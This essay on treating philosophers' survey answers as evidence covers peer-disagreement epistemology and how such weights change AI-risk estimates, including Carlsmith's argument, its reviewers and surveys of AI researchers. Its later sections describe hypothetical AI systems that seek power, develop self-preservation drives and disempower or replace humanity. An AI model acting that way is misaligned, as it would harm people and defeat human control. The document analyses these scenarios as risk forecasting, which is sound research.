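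Two-boxing is favoured by 77% of decision theorists and 54% of other philosophers. If training in decision theory explained the whole gap, about half of the one-boxers who entered the field would have had to change their minds. A reader who thinks training explains half of the gap could use the midpoint, about 66%, as the share for two-boxing. But only about 45 decision theorists chose a side in 2020, so chance alone could move their figure by 12 points in either direction, which is as large as the adjustment from 54% to 66%.

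Selection could affect meta-ethics too, since someone who thinks there are no moral truths may not want to spend a career studying them. But meta-ethicists did not differ significantly from other philosophers on moral realism or internalism, so giving them extra weight on those questions would change little. They did differ on a more detailed question about the nature of morality. Leaving out "other" answers, 39.2% of meta-ethicists favoured non-naturalism, the view that moral facts exist but are not part of the natural world, compared with 28.5% of other philosophers. They also favoured expressivism, the view that moral judgments express attitudes such as disapproval, more often than other philosophers did (16.3% compared with 11.3%).

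These two views are rivals, so knowing the arguments does not seem to bring meta-ethicists to agreement. The samples are again small.

Philosophers of cognitive science favour physicalism more than other philosophers do, but they too are a small group. Physicalism's correlation with working in the field is 0.21, about the same as its correlation with an interest in numbers. People who enjoy data may be drawn to both cognitive science and physicalism, rather than becoming physicalists because of what they learned in the field.

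Philosophers of mind differ little from their colleagues on physicalism, so even counting their answers alone would raise physicalism's share by only about five points. Leaving out the "other" answers has a larger effect, raising the share by about ten points.

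## Whether a split among philosophers is evidence at all

Anyone who turns survey shares into weights assumes that philosophers' answers have some connection with the truth. Bourget and Chalmers, who organised the surveys, declined to claim that a view's popularity among philosophers is a guide to its truth, in the way that scientists' agreement on evolution or climate change is. Their reason was that views arguably converge less over time in philosophy than in science, even though philosophers have spent years on their questions and might count as experts on them. They took the same position after the 2020 survey, writing that philosophers' views might give some guidance if philosophy tends to converge to the truth, but that it is not clear that it does.

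### What the split could show

In a 2020 survey, 1,067 philosophers favoured moral realism and 449 opposed it. A reader can ask whether this split makes realism more likely to be true, and whether it shows that she has been too confident for or against it.

Whether the split makes realism more likely depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of such a split if realism is true divided by its probability if realism is false. Multiplying the prior odds of realism by this ratio gives the new odds. If philosophers would have been just as likely to give these answers either way, the ratio is 1 and the survey leaves the odds unchanged. This can happen even when the split is lopsided, since something about their upbringing could make 70% of philosophers realists whether or not there are any moral facts.

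Evidence about whether someone has been too confident is evidence about her own reliability, which philosophers call higher-order evidence. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, gives the example of a doctor who works out a patient's dose and then learns that someone had given her a drug that causes 99% of people to make mistakes in such tasks. The news is not evidence for any particular dose, but she should lose confidence in her answer and ask a colleague to check it, even if she is among the 1% whom the drug does not impair.

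Disagreement among philosophers could also give a reader reason to doubt her own judgment. Suppose studying the arguments raised her credence in moral realism from 50% to 95%. That is reasonable only if judgments like hers are right about 19 times out of 20. But the philosophers who took a side in the survey were less reliable than that on this question, since 70% of them were right if realism is true and 30% if it is false.

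A likelihood ratio of 1 means that philosophers' judgments about realism don't depend on whether realism is true. Unless she has reason to think she judges such things better than they do, she should treat her own judgment as equally uninformative and go back to 50%.

The table compares her with a reader whose credence in realism is 50%. The earlier calculation gave a ratio of roughly 5 for philosophers who are right 55% of the time and whose answers have a correlation of 0.05.

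| Likelihood ratio | Reader at 50% | Reader at 95% who trusts her own reasoning | Reader at 95% who sets her own reasoning aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 95% | 50% |
| 5 | 83% | 99% | 83% |

The reader who is 50% sure of realism needs to know only the ratio, but for the reader who is 95% sure, the ratio matters less than whether she should keep trusting her own reasoning. Someone who was 95% sure that realism is false would face the same choice, and setting his own reasoning aside would raise his confidence in realism even if the ratio were 1.

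### Whether philosophers converge

In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2014), Chalmers argues that philosophers have converged on true answers to the big questions far less than mathematicians and natural scientists have. By his count, mathematicians had clearly solved about ten of the 23 open problems that David Hilbert listed in 1900, and partly solved seven more. Philosophers have not reached universal agreement on any of the problems in Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912).

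Chalmers also uses the 2009 survey. Only one view, that there is an external world and we can know about it, had more than 80% support. Six others had more than 60%. On the remaining 23 questions, the leading view had less than 60%.

His explanation is that philosophical arguments nearly always have a premise that opponents can reject without giving up much else they believe. Internalists, for example, can deny that the amoralist makes real moral judgments, and so keep their view in a slightly more complicated form. A chemist who rejected a well-replicated experiment would have to give up much more.

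Chalmers thinks philosophers have converged on smaller claims, especially negative ones. One of his examples is that knowledge is not just justified true belief, since a person can have good reasons for a true belief and still be right only by luck. Yet even agreement on this example looks doubtful, because 23.6% of respondents to the 2020 PhilPapers survey favoured analysing knowledge as justified true belief, though some of them may have had a more refined version in mind.

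Between the 2009 and 2020 surveys, opinion in comparable departments moved further towards some majority views, such as that free will is compatible with determinism. It also moved towards several views that had been less popular than their rivals, including externalism about moral motivation and the view that aesthetic value is subjective. These changes don't look like convergence, though eleven years is a short time in philosophy.

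The likelihood ratio can differ from 1 even when philosophers do not converge. If the arguments on a question only weakly favour the correct answer, philosophers could stay split 60 to 40 for centuries, with the majority correct. Chalmers allows that 10–20% more philosophers may have true beliefs about the big questions of 1809 today than did then. This assumes that the shifts towards atheism and physicalism were towards the truth, which theists and dualists deny.

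Smith (2024), in *Philosophical Agreement and Philosophical Progress*, argues that even if philosophers agreed, their agreement would often not be evidence of truth. Condorcet's jury theorem requires voters who do better than chance on average, and Smith thinks we have no good reason to believe this of philosophers. She relies on research into "myside bias", the tendency to judge evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. In a 1979 experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same two invented studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and the other that it does not. Each group found the study that supported its own view more convincing. Intelligence does not seem to protect people from this bias.

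If philosophers reason this way, those who begin with a strong opinion will mostly keep it, so whether they end up right will depend on whether they started out right. Smith sees no reason to expect most of them did. Scientists have the same bias, but experiments can eventually force them to give up a mistaken theory.

Her argument applies to some AI-relevant questions more than others. Most people have convictions about right and wrong long before they study philosophy, but few have any about Newcomb's problem. Smith warns, though, that students can also become attached to abstract views early in their training.

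If a reader has no good reason to think that philosophers do better than chance, the ratio is 1 only if they are as likely to do worse than chance as better. Suppose she thinks there is an 80% chance that philosophers are right about moral realism 55% of the time, and a 20% chance that they are right only 45% of the time. The ratio then falls from 5 to about 2.3, which would still raise a credence of 50% to 70%. She might think 55% more likely than 45% because philosophers have practice in spotting bad arguments. Smith could reply that they mostly look for flaws in arguments they already dislike.

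### Conciliationism

Conciliationists think people should often become much less confident when they learn that equally qualified people disagree with them. Kelly (2006) uses the term "epistemic peers" for people who are equals in qualities such as intelligence and honesty and in their exposure to the evidence and arguments.

Christensen's main example is a restaurant bill. Two friends each work out each person's share in their heads, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. They have often done this before, and when they disagreed, each was right about equally often. Neither is unusually tired or drunk tonight. Christensen thinks that each should now find the two answers about equally likely. The friend who got $43 can't dismiss the other by saying, "The answer is $43, so she must have made a mistake this time."

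Conciliationists object to this reply by appealing to a principle called Independence, which says that when you decide how much to trust someone who disagrees with you, you should set aside the reasoning that led you to your side. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and disagreement*, points out that otherwise you could reach the absurd conclusion that you are a better judge than your friend merely by noting each disagreement and assuming that she made most of the mistakes.

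Conciliation does not always mean averaging. In *Disagreement as Evidence*, Christensen imagines a doctor who is 97% confident in a dose and finds that an equally good colleague, working separately, is 96% confident in it. The first doctor should become more confident, although averaging would make her slightly less so.

Critics answer with a different restaurant case. You check your figure of $43 several times on paper and with a reliable calculator. Your friend seems to do the same, but gets $45. Many people think you should hardly change your mind. Christensen replies that this verdict need not violate Independence. When two people check so carefully and still disagree, one of them is probably joking, lying or badly confused, and you can rule this out more easily for yourself than for her. This reply does not help the reader who is 95% sure of moral realism, because meta-ethics has no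 comparably reliable way to check an answer.

Elga denies that conciliationism would require thoughtful people to suspend judgment about almost everything interesting. In his example, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion, and also about God, psychology and many other moral questions. If Ann sets aside everything they disagree about, she has too little left to judge whether the two of them are equally reliable. She therefore has no grounds for counting Beth as a peer, and need not revise her view of abortion in response to their disagreement.

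This defence works less well for the philosophers in the survey. In 2020, whether respondents accepted moral realism explained only about 2.9% of the variation in their answers to the other questions. The organisers looked for large clusters of closely related views and found none. A realist can therefore usually find plenty of common ground on which to judge an anti-realist, including logic, the external world and the quality of each other's published work.

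Other conciliationists accept the sceptical result. According to Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, Jonathan Matheson accepts it both for idealised cases with two equally informed peers and for everyday disagreements with many parties. Christensen thinks that philosophers often hold controversial views too confidently, but that this may help the field. A field may learn more when its members explore many answers, and people may explore an answer more energetically if they are irrationally sure of it. If so, philosophers' confidence in their views is a poor guide to how confident others should be in them.

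### Kelly's objection

Kelly (2010) accepts that some disagreements call for suspending judgment. If two people with equally good eyesight watch the same close race and see different horses win, neither should be confident until they learn more. But he objects to always giving peers' opinions equal weight, because this can ignore the evidence those opinions are based on.

In Christensen's version of one of Kelly's examples, Rita and Wayne are equally reliable and study the same evidence, which supports a credence of 0.8. Rita reaches 0.8, but Wayne makes a mistake and reaches 0.2. If they average their credences, both end up at 0.5. Kelly thinks it is wrong to call them equally rational at that point, since Rita had read the evidence correctly. Two people who had both misread it, at 0.2 and 0.4, could likewise average to 0.3 and count as rational, even though the evidence strongly supports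 the claim they doubt.

Christensen grants that Wayne's credence of 0.5 is not fully rational. Conciliationism, as he understands it, only describes how to respond to one kind of evidence, the news that a peer disagrees. Responding well to that news does not undo an earlier mistake, and Wayne still has a reason to move further towards 0.8. But Rita also had evidence that she might be wrong, and she should not ignore it just because it was misleading.

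On Kelly's view, what the reader at 95% should believe depends partly on how good the arguments for moral realism really are. If they are excellent and she understood them, she can stay well above 50%, but if they are poor, she should never have been at 95%. This view is plausible, but it is little help to someone who turned to the survey because she could not judge the arguments. Her position also differs from Rita's, because most of the philosophers who disagree with her know the debate better than she does.

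### Does conciliationism undermine itself?

Weatherson points out that the view that peers' opinions deserve equal weight is itself a philosophical position, and philosophers disagree about it. Christensen holds this view and has given a lecture on the subject titled *Why You Should Not Believe The Conclusion of This Talk*. He thinks philosophers are about evenly split on it, so by his own principle he should not be confident that it is true.

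Elga considers this a serious problem, because a basic rule that sometimes requires people not to follow it is inconsistent. He solves it by not applying the rule to itself. Christensen replies that much weaker rules face the same difficulty. Suppose you think about a question for ten minutes, then learn that many smarter and better-informed people studied it independently for years and unanimously reached the opposite conclusion. Surely you should become less confident. But if such people unanimously rejected that advice, following it would mean doubting the advice itself.

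Nearly everyone accepts the weaker rule, so people can remain confident in it, whereas conciliationism is now controversial. Christensen concedes that even people strongly drawn to conciliationism should not be confident that it is correct.

Even if the reader doubts conciliationism, her credence in realism should still be below 95%. Suppose the likelihood ratio is 1 and she thinks conciliationism is 50% likely to be right. Her credence should be 50% if it is right and 95% if it is wrong, which averages to about 73%. Averaging is also disputable, as it was when she hedged between decision theories, but any reasonable compromise would be lower than 95%.

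### Sceptics and defenders of philosophical knowledge

Some philosophers conclude from the disagreement in their field that no philosophical judgments are justified. *Epistemic progress despite systematic disagreement* sets out their reasoning. They argue that the best explanation for philosophers' failure to converge is that most or all of them are unreliable. Because there is no agreed way to pick out the reliable ones, even a philosopher with good arguments has reason to doubt her conclusions.

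Jason Brennan applied a similar argument to outsiders in 2010. He imagined someone with no philosophical opinions who wants true ones but equally wants to avoid false ones. He argued that she has no good reason to take up philosophy, because most people who study it end up with false beliefs. The strength of this argument depends on how finely we divide the questions. In 2020, the most popular of five answers about the nature of morality had 31.6% support, so fewer than a third of respondents chose the right one, whichever it is. But on the broader question of whether moral realism is true, most respondents who took a side said yes, so most of them were right if it is true.

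Bryan Frances has studied "renegades", people who keep a belief although they know that better-qualified people reject it. He thinks philosophers are often in this position and often should give up the belief. Helen Beebee argued in 2018 that philosophers do not know whether many of their substantive claims are true. She proposed that philosophy should aim to find positions that survive careful examination, rather than to discover which is true. If philosophers answer surveys in that spirit, 62% support for moral realism measures how many find it worth defending, not how likely it is to be true.

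Defenders of philosophical knowledge usually distinguish what one person knows from what a field knows. Chalmers thinks disagreement prevents philosophers from collectively knowing the answers to most of the big questions, but that a good argument can still give an individual knowledge. He says he would still know that he is conscious however many colleagues denied that consciousness exists. Smith also allows that individual philosophers may know things, though she thinks agreement among philosophers is often uninformative.

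But if some philosophers know whether moral realism is true, the survey does not show which ones. Outsiders can hardly use knowledge that a philosopher cannot pass on to her colleagues. *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) suggests looking for progress in small research communities within philosophy rather than in the whole profession, which would give outsiders some reason to trust what philosophers tell them. A group working on one version of internalism might well learn exactly what that version implies. That would help check a bridge claim about machines, but it would not settle whether internalism is true.

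Chalmers leaves open whether humans are intelligent enough to answer the big questions. If they are not, he suggests, people could enhance their own intelligence, or build artificial beings that might eventually find the answers.

### The modesty dispute

Writers on catastrophic risk have had a similar argument. In a 2017 essay, Gregory Lewis, a doctor who has worked on biological risks, defended "epistemic modesty". He thinks that when you form an overall opinion, you should give your own judgment no more weight than that of anyone equally well placed to judge, and less than an expert's.

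Lewis still wants people to think for themselves. He distinguishes a person's credence "by my lights", based on her own view of the arguments, from her credence "all things considered", which takes account of what others think. The reader could report that moral realism looks 95% likely by her lights and then use 60% in an estimate of AI risk. Keeping the two apart also prevents double counting. If people report only opinions they have already adjusted towards each other's, anyone who combines those opinions will count some judgments more than once.

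The PhilPapers survey had no question about whether respondents had adjusted their answers for their colleagues' disagreement. If most philosophers had fully adjusted, we might expect many of them to be undecided about moral realism. But only 12.7% of those familiar with the issue gave an "other" answer, and not all of those were undecided. So most respondents were probably reporting their own assessment of the issue, setting aside what their colleagues thought.

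Yudkowsky attacked modesty the same year in his book *Inadequate Equilibria*. He argues that before deferring to experts, you should look at whether their field rewards people for being right. It is very hard to beat the stock market, because anyone who spots a mispriced share can make money by trading it. But he thought the Bank of Japan's monetary policy was badly wrong, and its governors did not stand to gain personally by correcting it. An outsider who sided with the bank's critics could reasonably think she knew better than the people in charge.

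Philosophy does poorly on this test. Philosophers advance by publishing original and well-defended papers. They can't be rewarded for being right about moral realism, because nobody can check who is right. This is a good reason not to defer to them automatically, and it fits Yudkowsky's own refusal to follow most decision theorists on Newcomb's problem.

The same test also counts against the outsider. Nothing rewards a LessWrong reader for being right about moral realism or penalises her for being wrong. Lewis complains that people who explain away the experts' opinions seldom examine their own as harshly. If nobody gets useful feedback on a question, everyone should be less confident about it, including the people who noticed the problem. Yudkowsky's approach is more persuasive where an outsider can test her opinion, as she can with an economic forecast.

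### How philosophers see their own field

The 2020 survey included three questions that bear on this dispute.

| Question | Answers (%) | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Is there any philosophical progress? | A lot 41.7, a little 46.6, none 3.8 | 1,775 |
| Is there any philosophical knowledge? | A lot 56.2, a little 32.5, none 3.6 | 1,110 |
| Can two people with the same evidence rationally disagree? | Yes 70.2, no 19.4 | 995 |

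Few philosophers are complete sceptics about their field. But using their survey answers to show that they are reliable would be circular, because whether there is philosophical knowledge is itself a philosophical question. People who think there is none may also be less likely to become philosophers, or to stay in the profession.

The answers about progress don't show that philosophers are getting closer to the truth on the questions relevant to AI, because progress can also mean inventing new theories, finding better arguments or understanding an old problem more clearly. Chalmers thinks philosophers have done all three without converging on the big questions.

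Similarly, the 56.2% who think there is a lot of philosophical knowledge may mostly have smaller matters in mind, such as what follows from a theory or which arguments fail. On the bigger questions, disagreement limits how many respondents can have such knowledge, because nobody can know something false. At most 41% of respondents familiar with the debate about moral motivation know the answer, or at most 39% if externalism is true.

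The answers about rational disagreement seem the most helpful to a reader who wants to stay at 95%. If people with the same evidence can rationally disagree, then neither she nor the 449 philosophers who reject moral realism need have made a mistake. Christensen thinks that even this would not let her ignore them. He imagines two doctors who have studied the same patient and know of two possible diagnoses. One doctor cares more about how simple a diagnosis is and gives the simpler one a 65% chance. The other cares more about how well a diagnosis fits the test results and gives the simpler one a 35% chance. The treatment for the simpler diagnosis is excruciatingly painful. Christensen thinks it would be wrong for the first doctor to admit that her colleague's opinion is just as reasonable as her own and then order the painful treatment simply because her opinion is the one she happened to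 reach.

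## How much the weights change an estimate of AI risk

Once a reader has a credence in a philosophical position, she needs two more numbers to work out how it affects the risk from AI: the chance of catastrophe if the position is true and the chance if it is false. If c is her credence in the position, then:

chance of catastrophe = (chance if true × c) + (chance if false × (1 − c))

The credence in a premise affects the risk estimate only to the extent that the risk differs depending on whether the premise is true. If someone thinks AI is equally dangerous whether or not moral realism is true, the survey's answers about moral realism won't change their estimate.

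### An invented example

Suppose catastrophe is 5% likely if capable machines would become moral and 20% likely if they would not. Both numbers are invented. As her credence that machines would become moral, the reader uses the share of philosophers who accept both moral realism and internalism. The 2020 answers allow figures of 3% (the smallest possible overlap), 25% (if the two answers are independent) and 36% (the same, without the "other" answers). With 25%, the calculation is:

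0.05 × 0.25 + 0.20 × 0.75 = 0.1625

The resulting estimate is about 16.3%. It is 19.6% with the smallest credence, 3%, and 14.6% with the largest, 36%, so a twelvefold increase in the credence lowers the estimate by only five percentage points. A government that would act on any risk above 10% would act in all three cases. Similarly, large stakes can determine what someone unsure about decision theory should choose in Newcomb's problem.

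The table repeats the calculation with other invented chances.

| Chance of catastrophe if machines would become moral (%) | Chance if they would not (%) | Estimate at 3% credence | Estimate at 25% credence | Estimate at 36% credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 19.6 | 16.3 | 14.6 |
| 18 | 20 | 19.9 | 19.5 | 19.3 |
| 1 | 80 | 77.6 | 60.3 | 51.6 |
| 25 | 20 | 20.2 | 21.3 | 21.8 |

The survey hardly changes the estimate in the second row, which might suit someone who expects most of the danger to come from accidents and human misuse. It changes the estimate a great deal in the third row, where the reader thinks AI is almost safe if machines would become moral and probably disastrous otherwise. In the last row, the reader fears that a perfectly moral machine would have good reasons to replace humanity, so a higher credence that machines would become moral raises her estimate.

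All four rows overstate the survey's effect because they assume that machines would become moral whenever realism and internalism are both true. The four further conditions illustrated by the lift machine must also hold. If each has the same invented 50% chance as before, machines would become moral in only one in 16 of those cases. The chance of catastrophe is then 19.1% if both positions are true and 20% if they are not. Raising the credence that both are true from 3% to 36% now lowers the estimate by about 0.3 percentage points.

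### Views that philosophers hold together

Some readers will want to combine positions. For example, a reader might think machines would become moral if moral realism is true and the Humean view of practical reason is false. On the Humean view, reason only serves goals the agent already has. In 2020, 62.1% of philosophers favoured realism and 69.4% did not favour the Humean view. Multiplying the two shares gives 43%.

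But realists are less likely than other philosophers to be Humeans. The correlation between the two views is −0.40, one of the stronger in the survey. Correcting for it in the same way as for realism and internalism raises the share from 43% to about 52%. With the chances from the first row of the table, this lowers the estimated chance of catastrophe from 13.5% to 12.2%.

Multiplying the percentages can also overstate how many philosophers hold two views together. Physicalism had 51.9% support and moral non-naturalism had 26.6%, so about 14% of philosophers would hold both views if the answers were independent. But the answers have a correlation of −0.40, which reduces the share to about 5%. This correction is approximate, like the earlier one.

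The share of philosophers who hold two views, even when correct, is not the same as a reader's credence in both. A reader can avoid the multiplication error by asking how likely the second view is if the first is true. Carlsmith estimated his six premises this way, but he warns that it is hard. People struggle to imagine what they would believe if they learned that the earlier premises were true, so they may treat the premises as less closely connected than they are.

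### Other routes to catastrophe

The conclusion of an AI risk argument can be true even if one of its premises is false, because catastrophe might come about in another way.

The formula represents these other routes as the chance of catastrophe if machines would become moral. Readers who are more confident that machines would become moral have more reason to consider these routes, because leaving them out lowers their estimates more. The estimate drops only from 16.3% to 15% for a reader with a credence of 25%, but from 6.5% to 2% for one with a credence of 90%.

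It would be the same mistake to multiply Carlsmith's estimate of about 5% by physicalism's 51.9% share of survey answers, which would cut it to 2.7%. That calculation assumes capable machines are impossible unless physicalism is true, but Chalmers rejects physicalism and still expects such machines.

Carlsmith says his own figure is a lower bound for the kind of catastrophe he studied, in which AI systems seek power because of problems with their goals. For example, someone might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, even without the strong incentives that his second premise describes. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. He also left out catastrophes in which AI gives power to the wrong people.

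*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) instead lists the ways humanity could survive. It starts from an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Scientific obstacles could keep AI from becoming so powerful, or people could ban the research. Powerful systems could have goals that lead them to spare us, or people could reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones.

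Philosophers' views on morality and motivation bear mainly on the third story, about goals. Suppose each story has a 30% chance of coming true if the ones before it fail. The risk is the chance that all four fail, which is 0.7⁴, or 24%. If a reader raised the third story's chance from 30% to 50% because of the survey, the risk would fall to 17%.

### Carlsmith's estimate and its reviewers

Carlsmith's 2021 figures are now mainly of historical interest, but they show how much a survey-based weight would change a real estimate. He gave his six premises credences of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, which multiply to about 5%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. His first premise was that by 2070 people will be able to build systems that plan, understand power and outperform the best humans at tasks such as scientific research. AI systems now prove new theorems and finish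 long software projects, so 65% looks low. Raising it to 95% and keeping the other credences the same gives 7.5%.

In discussing his sixth premise, that the disempowerment of humanity would be a catastrophe, he considered the idea that intelligent machines converge on what is right. If the machines that took over had excellent goals, the future might still be good. He thinks "intrinsic rightness" is a bad reason to expect such goals. If engineers program a machine to lose at chess, making it more intelligent will not lead it to see that it ought to win, or that it ought to reduce poverty instead.

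A reader who disagrees with Carlsmith could lower his 95% in proportion to her credence in convergence. Credences of 3%, 25% and 36% would lower his estimate from 5.1% to 5.0%, 3.9% and 3.3%, respectively. Carlsmith says his central estimate varied between 1% and 10%, partly "depending on my mood".

Even these small reductions are probably too large. The sixth premise applies only if machines have already taken power from nearly everyone, which is evidence that they did not become moral. If moral machines would be a quarter as likely as other machines to take power, a 25% credence that the machines became moral should fall to about 8% once they have taken it. The estimate would then be 4.7% instead of 3.9%.

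Open Philanthropy published reviews of the report by 12 people, whose overall estimates ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%. At least four of them are philosophers: Ben Levinstein, Christian Tarsney, David Thorstad and David Wallace. Their answers are the closest substitute for a large survey of philosophers' views on premises like these, which does not appear to exist. However, four invited reviewers cannot represent the profession. The table also includes the median answers of 21 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting competitions, who reviewed the report in 2023.

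| Premise (credence in %, given the earlier premises) | Carlsmith | Levinstein | Tarsney | Thorstad | Wallace | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable systems are possible by 2070 | 65 | 75 | 55 | 75 | 10 | 80 |
| Strong incentives to build them | 80 | 65 | 80 | 20 | 80 | 90 |
| Safe systems are much harder to build | 40 | 65 | 50 | 0.1 | 30 | 58 |
| Some systems seek power and do great damage | 65 | 80 | 40 | 30 | 95 | 25 |
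| They disempower humanity | 40 | 50 | 50 | 0.5 | 75 | 5 |
| This is a catastrophe | 95 | 90 | 80 | 98 | none given | 40 |
| Overall | 5 | 12 | 3.5 | 0.00002 | 2 | 1 |

Levinstein's overall estimate is about 600,000 times Thorstad's. Most of this gap comes from the premises that safe systems are much harder to build and that machines would disempower humanity. If Thorstad had given each of these two premises 40%, as Carlsmith did, his overall estimate would have been 0.7%.

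In a later paper, Thorstad explains why he doubts such premises. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would have a flawed goal, he argues, but would not take over the world. His bank-robbery example suggests he also doubts that a machine that found power useful would go that far to get it. A philosopher could take either side of this dispute whatever her views on moral realism, internalism or physicalism.

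The superforecasters' figures show another problem with combining answers to separate questions. Their median estimates for the six premises multiply to 0.2%, but their median estimate for all the premises together was 1%. The median for each premise can come from a different person, so the product may not match anyone's opinion. Combining the percentages of philosophers who chose particular answers to separate questions has the same problem.

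Some reviewers, including the AI risk researcher Nate Soares, objected to multiplying so many premises. People seldom give any premise a credence near 100%, so adding premises tends to lower the result. Six premises at 80% each give 26%, and ten give 11%. Carlsmith checked for this by restating his argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This was a weak test because he had deliberately kept his numbers consistent. Anyone who adds physicalism, orthogonality and a decision theory as extra factors will get a lower estimate, even if she has learned nothing new about AI.

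### Asking AI experts directly

A survey that asks about AI itself needs no bridge claim. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. About 10% (111 people) took part. Two thirds were academics, and smaller groups worked in industry or on AI safety. They rated their familiarity with several technical ideas and their agreement with nine statements, some of which resemble AI risk premises.

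| Statement | Agreed (%) |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77 |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37 |
| We can always just turn off AIs that behave badly | 35 |

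Respondents tended to see AI either as a tool that people can control or as an agent that people may be unable to control. Of the nine statements in the survey, the one about self-preservation is closest to the premise that most goals give a system reasons to gain power. But someone could agree with that statement and still doubt that machines would disempower humanity. None of the statements is about whether high intelligence guarantees good goals, so the survey cannot replace the estimates of support for orthogonality.

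Many respondents did not know the arguments they were implicitly judging. Most (63%) had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea behind the third premise, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. People who knew it better were somewhat less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated (correlation −0.23). Field suggests that some scepticism about AI safety comes from unfamiliarity with the research.

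Selection could also explain this correlation, as it could explain why most philosophers of religion are theists. People who already worry about AI have more reason to read about instrumental convergence. Field also gave each respondent one of four short articles at random. Three warned about technology, and the fourth was a news story that did not mention existential risk. None clearly changed respondents' opinions. This is weak evidence against the idea that sceptics only need to hear the arguments, since the reading took only a few minutes. The differences between professions are also uncertain, because the averages for safety researchers are consistent with a group of only seven people.

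Larger surveys have had trouble with the wording of their questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* discusses a poll by the research group AI Impacts in which half of the respondents saw at least a 5% chance of AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because he thought many questions assumed the viewpoint of people who fear such a catastrophe.

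Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a University College London survey of more than 4,000 researchers. Only 3% named existential risk as the one thing that worried them most about AI. A researcher can think extinction is 5% likely and still worry more about fake news, which is already here.

Even among people who work on AI risk, estimates depend on who answers. For *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* (2021), Rob Bensinger wrote to about 117 such people, and 44 replied. They gave a median probability of 30% to an existential catastrophe caused by AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended. Another survey of a similar community around the same time had 75 respondents and a median of 10%, although its question covered every kind of existential catastrophe from AI. One likely reason for the difference is that Bensinger's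 sample included more people from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he worked. The respondents from the institute gave a median of 70%.
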